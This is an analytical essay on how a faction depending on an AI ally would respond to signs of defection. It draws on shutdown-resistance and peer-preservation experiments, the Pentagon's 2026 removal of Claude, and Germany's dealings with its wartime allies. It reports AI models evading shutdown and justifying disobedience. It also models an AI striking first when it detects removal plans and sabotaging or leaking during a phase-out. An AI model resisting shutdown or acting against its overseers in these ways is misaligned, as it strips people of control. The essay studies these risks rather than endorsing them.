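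Weakening the faction's fallback affects the decision differently from misleading leaders about it. If the fallback is still good but the AI has convinced leaders otherwise, they are wrong to keep the AI when the chance of defection is 32%. But if the AI has actually reduced the fallback's quality to 40%, the threshold for dropping the AI is 35%, so keeping it is justified.

### Do the experiments show intent?

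Sceptics reply that odd behaviour in an artificial test doesn't show that an AI is pursuing its own aims. The shutdown experiments are the best evidence for judging this objection, because other researchers have examined them closely.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow a shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

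Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more mundane explanation: the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. In a similar set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of runs when given a plain warning to do so. In most of the other runs, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the researchers specified that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, the model did so in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when they told it that they would wipe it and install a newer model. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini.

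This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those three models, but the researchers didn't try their wording on Grok 4, which had resisted clearer instructions. A commenter on the post argues that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is using the reasoning that worries people, since staying switched on helps with nearly any task. Instructions currently outweigh that reasoning, but nobody can write an instruction for every situation. A defender of the findings replies that avoiding one shutdown because it interrupts an assigned job is different from wanting to survive in general, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first.

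An AI ally could resist removal simply because it would interrupt its assigned job, such as keeping the air defences running. A clear order should easily solve the problem if the system is confused about what it is meant to do, but might not if it has aims of its own.

Thorstad adds that no model in the maths test could have done significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the difficulty came from one model out of thirteen. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a broader finding by a Google DeepMind team: scheming almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress how important the goal was. Businesses rarely use such language, but a government at war might. Dawn Song, one of the peer-preservation researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't use it either.

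The peer-preservation replication also gives some evidence that the misbehavior wasn't just confusion. In 99% of the transcripts where the model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning included an acknowledgment that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so. An AI classified the transcripts, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but Kimi K2.5 had at least detected the conflict.

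Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Rogelberg cites a review by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts where AI systems acted against users' intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That is about four in a thousand, and the category is broad enough to include ordinary failures. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that AI agents can do real damage, whatever the motive.

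The objection is therefore stronger against some claims than others. An inflated score misleads a committee whether or not the model meant it to, and many weak arguments can persuade people even if the model had no plan to do so. But an AI has to plan ahead to hide its defection or to take over work so that it becomes irreplaceable, and the evidence for such planning is thin.

### When each side expects the other to move first

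An AI that looks ahead could also strike early because it expects removal. Schelling described how reciprocal fear can increase even a small initial probability of attack through a "multiplier" effect. He imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Suppose the faction has no fallback, should cut off the ally only if the probability of defection exceeds 55%, and currently estimates that probability at 32%. It should keep the ally for now, but its leaders start preparing a cut-off in case the evidence gets worse. Assume the cut-off itself would be too quick to resist, so the danger comes from the preparations. If an ally that would otherwise have stayed loyal has a 35% chance of noticing them and striking first, the probability of defection rises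 to 56%. The leaders now have reason to go ahead, although they have learned nothing new about the ally's original intentions. An ally that can make the same calculation has more reason to expect removal, and so more reason to strike.

The 35% figure is invented, and no experiment provides a real one. The spiral requires an AI that detects the preparations, tries to avoid removal and would gain by acting early. In the blackmail simulation, a model detected the preparations and acted on them. In Google DeepMind's test, threatening to wipe models with clear instructions did not change their behavior, so they showed no sign of the fear that drives the spiral.

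If the danger is real, graded responses are riskier than they looked earlier, because narrowing an AI's permissions may alert it to the suspicion while leaving it able to act. A faction would do better to start by removing the access the AI could use to do the most damage, or to change permissions so routinely that a new restriction reveals nothing. It could also tell the AI that a pause is temporary and will end if it passes a test, though a suspicious AI might not believe this.

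Fear of provoking the ally can also stop a faction from acting after the ally has decided to defect, as it stopped Stalin from acting against German reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory.

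## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Leaders who decide to stop using an AI system still have to remove it from everything that depends on it. In 2026, this took the US Department of Defense more than seven months. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, relied on Anthropic's model Claude for classified work, and the United States went to war with Iran the day after the order to remove Claude.

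The Pentagon removed Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't suspect Claude of defection, so the case isn't evidence about whether leaders who depend on an AI believe warnings about it. But the decision was public and has a known date, which lets us measure the execution lag that followed.

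### What the two sides wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Judge Rita Lin recounts the negotiations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

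The Pentagon held that a vendor shouldn't decide how the military fights within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that people had to "trust your military to do the right thing", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He told the company he had many other vendors to choose from.

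The Pentagon's formal justification was closer to a fear of defection, but by Anthropic rather than Claude. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic.

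The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the Pentagon on a separate designation under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and did not require malice on Anthropic's part. One piece of evidence was that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem.

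Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeal judges called the model unpredictable and a "black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI. The Pentagon was about to replace Claude with several other such systems, which would not remove the danger if the danger was unpredictability.

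### From the order to the end of use

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company would continue serving the Pentagon for no more than six months.

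| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order the removal | 0 |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran | 1 |
| 3 to 5 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | 4 to 6 |
| 27 August | The six months run out; Lin rules for Anthropic | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael estimates that about 90% has moved | 195 |
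| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Sources give different dates for the formal designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, Anthropic received his letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March, as Fortune (2026) reported. The courts also differ by a day on the memo that told Pentagon staff to remove the products. Judge Lin dates it to 5 March, while the appeals court dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The memo called for removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, which meant by early September.

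Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* relays a *Washington Post* report that American forces at war in Iran were meanwhile relying on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, which includes Claude. Commanders told the newspaper that they would keep using Claude until they had a viable replacement, regardless of the president's orders.

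*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael gave the 90% estimate in a talk with reporters and expected to finish by the end of September. The figure has no unit, so the remaining 10% could have been a handful of minor systems or a few very important ones.

On 5 October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". By the Pentagon's account, the execution lag was at most 220 days, and removal ran more than five weeks past Hegseth's limit.

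### Whether Claude had already left Maven

Press reports seem to conflict with the official account. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the BBC, in a story carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cited several people who said the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before its October announcement. They said it was using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. The BBC also reported that analysts fed data from Maven into Claude to identify possible targets.

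The BBC doesn't say whether or when Claude stopped working inside Maven, and one of its sources described a demonstration from earlier in the year. Both accounts could be true if Maven switched from Claude over the summer and analysts kept using it elsewhere. Still, it would be a little odd for Claude to be helping with operations against Iran in late September if the main platform for that work had dropped it months before. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly.

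Michael had an interest in showing that the removal was going well, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have had reasons to stress how much the Pentagon needed Claude. If Michael is right, something other than the system that looked hardest to disentangle delayed the end of the removal.

Use of Anthropic's products may not have stopped completely even in October. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. He may just have been speaking loosely, but this denial is narrower than the October statement, which made no exceptions. The exchange appears in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, which seems to repost other outlets' stories.

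One possible exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding flaws in software. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos in April, when the department was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products. If any such use continues, the lag is longer than 220 days.

### What slowed the removal

Hegseth's many other vendors were not ready on the networks where the Pentagon most needed them. At the time of his order, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios reporting in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Elon Musk's company xAI had just won approval for classified work, but Axios's sources doubted that its model, Grok, would be an equivalent replacement for Claude. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government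 And Anthropic* notes that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. In June it was still testing the replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Each replacement also had to go through security certification. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, one contractor expected recertification to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon seems to have finished sooner, so that estimate was too long, at least for systems the leadership wanted replaced urgently.

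Replacing Claude involved more than changing the model. Many of the prompts and workflows in Maven were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Much of the burden on the Pentagon was the time all this took.

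Many users also thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, and that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Neither man was a neutral judge, but the alternatives may have improved. If users did come to prefer them, they were reluctant at first partly because the tools weren't good enough yet.

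Reluctance to give up Claude led some staff to depend on it more. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were busy using Claude to create new workflows, which someone would later have to replace.

Others waited because they expected the order not to last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch quickly or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. They had some reason to think the order might not last. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration still did not fully agree about Anthropic as late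 as September.

A reversal is still possible. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude again, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier.

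Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. This suggests that bureaucracy alone doesn't explain the Pentagon's delay. But the civilian agencies weren't using Claude to fight a war, and few had the same classified systems to recertify. Trump had also given the Pentagon six months, so most of its delay was planned.

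### Lockheed Martin and reliance on one model

The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected the loss of Claude to have minimal impact because it didn't rely on any single supplier of AI models. This looks like a small example of the second claim, since two organisations lost the same system and the one with alternatives expected far less trouble.

The comparison is uncertain for two reasons. Lockheed was making a forecast, and it had a strong incentive to reassure the Pentagon, which had just told its contractors to wind down their use of Claude. Lockheed may also have used Claude less than the Pentagon did, in which case it had little work to replace and the quality of its alternatives hardly mattered. We would need to know how much work Claude had been doing at Lockheed, and how long the company took to move it, to tell whether Lockheed had a good replacement or just didn't depend much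 on Claude.

Smaller contractors also reacted quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence companies in the portfolio of one investor, J2 Ventures, had stopped or cut back their use of Claude for defence work within days, while they were still looking for replacements. Their speed shows only how fast a firm can begin replacing Claude when its contracts are at stake. The commanders in Iran, by contrast, wanted a substitute before they stopped using it.

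Michael told reporters in September that one of the Pentagon's mistakes, apart from the dispute with Anthropic, was being "solely reliant on one model". He worried that the model might fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with an inferior tool. He wasn't talking about defection, but relying on several suppliers would help with that too, provided they don't all fail in the same way.

### How long a defecting AI would have had

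The Pentagon's dependence on Claude did not stop its leaders from deciding to remove it. The decision may have been easier because they didn't have to give it up immediately. Hegseth could announce a final break on the eve of a war and still use Claude for the war's first six months. A leader who suspects an AI of defection can't delay removing it as comfortably, because the AI would keep its access in the meantime.

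Lin thought the government's willingness to keep dealing with Anthropic showed that it didn't really fear sabotage. The new contract Michael was negotiating is good evidence for this. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, since a faction might well keep using an ally it feared until it had a replacement.

To see what such a delay could do, suppose that a defecting ally would spread its harm evenly over a year. In 220 days it would do 60% of it, which is past the 56% at which the faction with no fallback in the running example stops gaining from a full cut-off. (This is rough, because an ally that keeps working during a phase-out also keeps providing some of its help.)

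An army that feared its AI would probably move faster than the Pentagon did. The civilian agencies' experience suggests that blocking access can take hours or days. The Pentagon spent most of the 220 days finding, approving and installing replacements while Claude kept working, and it could have switched Claude off much sooner if it had accepted the disruption. It could also have taken Claude out of targeting first and left it in routine office work. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, although the law it acted under required it to find that none were reasonably available.

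In other ways, removing Claude was easier than removing a defecting AI would be. Anthropic promised a smooth transition, and nobody reported that Claude obstructed its removal. A defecting system would have known about the order from the first afternoon, because the president posted it on social media. It could have spent the next seven months leaking secrets, sabotaging the workflows its successors would inherit, or giving bad advice about targets.

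## How Germany responded when its allies prepared to leave the war

The Pentagon replaced Claude without suspecting it of defection. Germany had good reason to suspect Italy, Hungary, Romania and Finland in 1943 and 1944, when each was looking for a way out of the Second World War while German armies still relied on it. Unlike Stalin's treaty with Germany, which was mainly a promise of peace, these were working alliances against a common enemy. They are the closest historical parallel to a faction that suspects an ally it needs. (A good result here means only that Germany protected its own position. Its allies were right to leave.)

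### Why a dependent state draws closer

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two opposing fears that a state has about an ally. If it supports the ally too firmly, it may end up fighting the ally's wars, and if it holds back, the ally may abandon it. The more a state depends on its ally, the more it fears abandonment and tends to strengthen its own commitment. Before 1914, for example, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France tightened the alliance by promising more. France was in a stronger position with Britain and got Britain to promise more.

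A dependent state that hears its ally may leave should therefore offer it visits, weapons and assurances, which looks like the opposite of preparing for the ally's defection. Blankenship's *Promises under Pressure* (2018) makes a similar argument about great powers that protect weaker allies. Reassuring an ally weakens a great power's bargaining position, but the great power offers more reassurance when the ally could easily leave and its exit would harm the great power. Blankenship also argues that a great power can threaten to abandon an ally more credibly if it can get the same benefits elsewhere, which is close to the claim about fallbacks. He tested his theory on American alliances, where the usual worry was that an ally would drift away, not that it would make peace in the middle of a war.

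Snyder deliberately treats each state as a single actor and leaves out its internal politics. This omission is serious here because in Italy, Romania and Finland, the leader who had tied the country to Germany lost power before the country left the war.

### Italy in 1943

In May 1943, two months before the Allies landed in Sicily, Hitler ordered plans for occupying Italy and the Balkans in case Italy collapsed or made what he called a "treacherous" agreement with the enemy. He didn't want to break with Italy first or give it an excuse to defect, so his staff planned in secret. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel set up the headquarters of a new army group in Munich and disguised it as a rehabilitation centre for troops.

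On 25 July, the king of Italy dismissed Mussolini. The new government said it would go on fighting, but the Germans didn't believe it. Hitler first wanted to strike quickly and put the Fascists back in power. Rommel and others warned that this might turn the Italian officer corps against Germany and invite the Allies onto the mainland. So Germany kept up the alliance in public while preparing to end it. *The Italian Decision*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes a conference at Bologna on 15 August that settled little except that German units in southern Italy would be brought up to full strength and both countries would reduce their troops around the Brenner Pass.

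Reinforcing those units helped Italy against an Allied landing, as Snyder would predict, but it also put more Germans in position to disarm Italians, so a state can evidently draw closer to an ally and prepare for its defection with the same act.

When Italy announced its armistice on 8 September, the Germans carried out their plan, now called *Achse* ("Axis"). According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, they disarmed the Italian army and took over most of Italy and the areas it had occupied in Albania, Greece and Yugoslavia. Italian troops had guarded those areas for the Axis, and German troops now had to guard them while also fighting the Allies in Italy.

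### Hungary in March 1944

Hungary's government was talking secretly to the Americans and British but hid it poorly. Hungarian Review's *Official Enemies, Secret Allies Part III* recounts that the Germans saw signs of the contacts in the heavy traffic of messages and agents, and that the arrival of three American officers by parachute finally provoked them to act. Hitler ordered Operation Margarethe, an invasion his staff had prepared months earlier. It went ahead while Hungary's head of state, Miklós Horthy, was Hitler's guest.

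Hungarian Review's *19 March 1944* quotes a man who thought his reports on Hungary's talks with the Allies might have prompted the order to occupy the country. He may have overstated his own role, as people often do when they recall events. He attributed the order to Hitler's temper, but he also recalled that the plans had been ready for some time, so temper can explain at most the timing.

Germany wanted Hungary's territory as the Red Army approached, and Weapons and Warfare describes Hitler as fixated on the oilfields at Nagykanizsa. *Hitler's Troops Occupy Hungary* (1944), an Associated Press report in the Moberly Monitor-Index two days after Germany invaded, described scattered fighting and put the occupying force at more than 100,000 German and Romanian troops. That figure is unreliable because the report came from London in wartime.

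Germany now controlled Hungary's resources through a government of its choosing. Hi-story Lessons' *Germany Occupies Hungary* says that nobody organised resistance, and that Hungary's badly planned attempt to leave the alliance later that year failed in under a day. The Germans deported hundreds of thousands of Jews with help from Hungarian officials and police.

### Romania in August 1944

Romania supplied Germany with oil from the fields around Ploiești, and its soldiers held 160 miles of the 392-mile front of Army Group South Ukraine, the force facing the Soviets there. *The South Flank*, another chapter of American official history, points out that the army group depended entirely on Romanian railways but had no authority in the country.

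German archives contain many warnings that Romania might leave the war, but Trașcă (2024), in *The Third Reich and the Act of 23 August 1944*, finds that they contradicted each other. In February 1944, the German navy's liaison staff reported that Romania would desert only if the Eastern Front went badly or Turkey gave up its neutrality. In either case, Germany should expect Romania to withdraw unless its government changed. The Red Army entered Romania in March, and Turkey broke off relations with Germany on 2 August. Yet on 5 August, German military intelligence reported that the dictator Marshal Ion Antonescu and the army held all the power, and that the opposition had no movement capable of taking it from him.

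Andreas Schmidt, who led the organisation of Romania's German minority, had a good network of informants. Around 10 August, he travelled to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia to warn the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. Ribbentrop asked the German envoy in Bucharest, Manfred von Killinger, to check. Killinger called the claims "vicious rumors" and said there was no doubt about Romania's loyalty. To confirm the warning, Killinger would have had to admit that he had missed the danger. But Schmidt was also easy to dismiss, because he had lost standing through his dictatorial style and his reports were full of racial clichés about Jewish influence.

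By late July, the army group's staff thought that Antonescu had lost his authority and that everyone in Romania knew it except Antonescu himself, Killinger and General Erik Hansen, who headed the German military mission. On 21 July, their commander, Ferdinand Schörner, wrote to Hitler that leading Romanians were trying to contact the Allies. He suggested that a personal meeting with Hitler might strengthen Antonescu, a response that Snyder's theory would predict.

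Hitler and Antonescu met in early August, and each promised the other "everything possible". Schörner's successor, Johannes Friessner, used the occasion to ask for control of all German military activity in Romania. He also asked for permission to retreat to a line along the Carpathians and the lower Danube if he lost more divisions or the Romanians became unreliable. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, decided after the meeting that nothing needed to change, because Romania would stand by Germany "through thick and thin". The army's chief of staff said only that he hoped to give the order to retreat in time.

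Friessner had each of his two armies form a mobile regiment to deal with "possible surprises", but the high command kept moving his forces to other fronts. Between June and 13 August, the army group lost eleven divisions, nearly a third of its strength, including almost three quarters of its tank divisions.

The Soviets attacked on 20 August, and several Romanian divisions immediately collapsed or left their positions. Friessner's staff had worried so much about a political defection that they hadn't asked whether the Romanian army would still fight. On 23 August, King Michael had Antonescu arrested and announced that Romania was leaving the war. His government offered the German troops 15 days to withdraw.

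Hansen, who had been so wrong about Antonescu, this time correctly reported that the coup had wide support and that the Germans were too weak to reverse it. Alfred Gerstenberg, a Luftwaffe general, called the new government a small, frightened clique, and Hitler preferred his account. The next morning, 6,000 German troops marched on Bucharest and met strong resistance within ten minutes. The Luftwaffe then bombed the city, which gave Romania a pretext to declare war on Germany on 25 August. By then the Soviets were surrounding the German Sixth Army, and none of its divisions escaped intact.

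Germany also lost Ploiești. Trașcă cites an October report that its petrol production had fallen by 61% since April, though Allied bombing between April and August must account for some of that.

### Finland in September 1944

Germany used nickel from the Pechenga mines in the far north of Finland, and the Finnish army covered the flank of some 200,000 German troops there. In June 1944, Finland's president, Risto Ryti, promised Ribbentrop not to make a separate peace. Ryti resigned in early August, and on 4 August parliament gave the presidency to Marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim.

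The Germans guessed that Mannerheim might seek peace and tried to reassure him. *Defeat in the North*, another of the US Army's histories, describes Schörner arriving with promises to hold the Baltic coast and Keitel following two weeks later with medals. Mannerheim told Keitel on 17 August that Finland no longer considered itself bound by Ryti's promise. Keitel refused to accept the statement, saying he had no authority to receive political messages. The Germans were still surprised when Finland broke with them on 2 September, because they had half expected the Soviet terms to be too harsh for the Finns.

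Germany was much better prepared in Finland than in Romania. In September 1943, Hitler ordered the army to pull back to northern Lapland and hold the nickel mines if Finland left the war, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Lapin sota*. The withdrawal, called *Birke* ("birch"), began four days after Finland broke with Germany. When Soviet troops cut one corps' main line of retreat, the corps used another road it had built long before. The Finns also helped at first by agreeing to a schedule that let the Germans withdraw at their own pace while the Finns reported progress to Moscow. This arrangement lasted until 28 September.

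The Germans improvised an attack on the island of Suursaari, and it went badly. They had shelved a plan to seize the island because they lacked trained troops, but tried it anyway after a liaison officer reported that the Finnish commander there had said he would never fire on Germans. The garrison opened fire after the first 1,400 men had landed, and the Finns claimed 700 prisoners.

In early October, German planners concluded that northern Finland was no longer worth holding, partly because the armaments minister had said that Germany had enough nickel in stock. Hitler let the army retreat to Norway, and it devastated Finnish Lapland on the way. The Nevington War Museum's *Lapland War* puts casualties at around 4,000 on each side.

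| Ally | Signs Germany had | What it depended on | What could replace it | What it did beforehand | Result for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, September 1943 | Mussolini's fall six weeks earlier, signs of peace moves | Italian troops in Italy and the Balkans | German divisions, at the expense of other fronts | Planned from May, reinforced its troops in Italy | Disarmed the Italian army and held most of Italy |
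| Hungary, March 1944 | Detected contacts with the Western Allies | Oil, territory near the advancing front | Little, but it had troops to seize both | Prepared an invasion months ahead | Took control before Hungary could leave |
| Romania, August 1944 | Many warnings, often contradictory | Oil, railways, two fifths of the army group's front | Failing synthetic fuel, few spare troops | Reassured Antonescu, formed two mobile regiments, removed eleven divisions | Lost the oil and most of an army |
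| Finland, September 1944 | A new president who disowned the alliance pledge | Nickel, cover for its northern army | Nickel stocks, a line of retreat | Planned a withdrawal a year ahead | Lost the nickel mines but saved the army |

### Dependence or the missing fallback

If dependence made Germany passive, Germany should have done least where it had most to lose. It did do least in Romania, whose oil mattered more than anything the other three allies supplied. But Hitler also badly wanted Hungary's oil, and he invaded Hungary before it could leave the war. Dependence may even have encouraged the invasion by making Hungary's defection more frightening.

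The lack of a fallback fits the pattern somewhat better. Germany could replace Italian soldiers with its own, and it could retreat from Finland to where it no longer needed Finnish help. But its only substitute for Romanian oil was synthetic fuel, and Weapons and Warfare describes production of that fuel as failing.

Hungary also fits this explanation poorly. Germany had no other source ready to replace the Hungarian wells, so strictly speaking it had no fallback. It did have enough troops to take the wells. Counting those troops as a fallback makes the claim fit all four cases, but only by stretching the word to cover anything that made acting easier.

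Having a fallback can be a reason to believe a warning, but cause and effect may also run the other way, with belief in the warning leading to the fallback. Germany had few troops to spare in Romania partly because it had trusted Antonescu enough to move them, though the disasters on other fronts that summer would probably have drawn many of them away in any case. Germany had a way out of Finland because someone had taken the danger of Finland leaving the war seriously a year earlier.

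The nickel stocks are better evidence because the planners considered them before deciding. They were willing to give up the mines once they knew Germany could manage without them, though they also had other reasons, such as the danger to the army's supplies by sea. Finland had already left the alliance by then, so the stocks may have affected how far Germany retreated but can't have affected whether it believed Finland would leave.

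### The retreat Friessner asked for

A lack of troops doesn't explain everything Germany failed to do in Romania. Friessner's proposed retreat would have shortened the front and needed no extra divisions. It would also have reduced Germany's reliance on the Romanian army without ending the alliance. The proposed line ran in front of Ploiești, so Germany could have pulled back and kept the oilfields behind its front, although Weapons and Warfare argues that Hitler couldn't withdraw the Sixth Army because he needed the oil.

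*The South Flank* offers a better explanation. Antonescu had favoured this retreat in the spring, but by August he had decided that giving up more territory would be fatal for Romania. After he told the Germans so, the chance that Hitler would approve the retreat faded. Germany left its army exposed partly to please the leader it was counting on to keep Romania loyal.

This looks like the kind of warning-response gap that Snyder's theory would predict, because fear of losing the ally kept Germany from taking a precaution against losing it. The retreat might not have worked, however. Trașcă thinks the German and Romanian armies had no chance of holding that line because the Allies controlled the air. Retreating might still have saved some of the troops, but it might also have brought Antonescu down sooner.

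### Trust, troops and time

Trașcă puts most of the blame on Hitler's unlimited confidence in Antonescu. Hitler had reason to trust Antonescu himself, who had turned down armistice terms from the three main Allies and somewhat milder ones that the Soviets offered in secret. But German leaders mistook Antonescu's loyalty for Romania's, and should have asked how long he would be in charge rather than whether he would defect.

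Dependence alone doesn't explain this trust, because Hitler needed Hungary too, yet he stopped trusting Horthy once he learned of the secret talks. These sources don't rule out that dependence made Hitler readier to believe good news about an ally.

The beliefs of those lower down are more informative. The army group's staff, who depended on Romania for supplies and for much of their front line, were the most suspicious. Killinger and Hansen, who had vouched for Antonescu, were the most trusting. This resembles the psychology experiments, in which people were less ready to excuse a partner they needed for a job, but kinder to him when their own standing was at stake. Friessner fits this pattern less well. He had as much to lose as his staff but was more optimistic when he took command, which is apparently why their warning that the front could no longer withstand a full attack never went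 out.

Germany also had far more time to respond in some cases than in others. It had 45 days between Mussolini's fall and Italy's armistice, and 29 between Mannerheim's appointment and Finland's break with Germany. In Romania, the pro-German leader fell and the country left the alliance on the same day.

By August 1944, believing Schmidt's warning might not have helped Germany much. Even if Ribbentrop had accepted it immediately, he would have had about ten days before the Soviet attack, and the tank divisions had already gone. According to *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a collection of papers on military history, when the coup came Hitler could either occupy Romania as he had Italy, using divisions he needed elsewhere, or do nothing and lose the oil. In March, before the Allies landed in Normandy and the Soviets destroyed Army Group Centre, he had still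 been able to find the troops to occupy Hungary.

Geography also mattered. Hungary bordered German-held territory and was still some distance from the front, whereas the Germans could reach Finland only by sea or through the Arctic. In June, Ribbentrop suggested finding "a thousand reliable men" to take over the Finnish government, but Germany never acted on the idea, and most Finns supported their government.

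Troops and geography probably explain most of the difference between Germany's responses in Hungary and Romania. Misplaced trust explains why Germany did so little in Romania even with the means it had. Across the four cases, dependence alone poorly predicts inaction, though it may have helped block Friessner's retreat.

### Four cases under one leader

Hitler made the final decision in all four cases, so they are evidence about him as much as about alliances. The cases also influenced each other. Germany had already experienced Italy's defection when it planned for Hungary's, and news of Romania's request for an armistice made the Finns hurry. All four allies did try to leave, so the cases can't show how often Germany suspected a loyal ally or how much such suspicion harmed it. Some of the testimony comes from German officers who had reason after the war to blame Hitler or each other. Hansen's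 later account of his advice is more credible than most because his radio message from that night survives.

Germany's solution in Hungary would be hard to copy with an AI ally. An occupied country's oil wells and railways can keep working under a new government, but an AI's skills and aims are in the same system. Retraining the AI would be the closest equivalent to installing a new government, and the faction would need to know that the AI's aims had really changed.

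Germany also understood its allies' motives. They were losing the war and feared the Soviet Union, so the Germans could watch the front, the peace terms and the men in power for signs of a break. A faction may have no similar way to tell when an AI will defect. Romania and Finland offered the German troops time to leave because they wanted peace more than they wanted to destroy those troops. A defecting AI might not make the same offer. Rommel could plan Italy's occupation from a disguised headquarters in Munich, but an AI that handles a faction's correspondence might read such a plan.

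## How AI developers responded when their agents broke into outside systems

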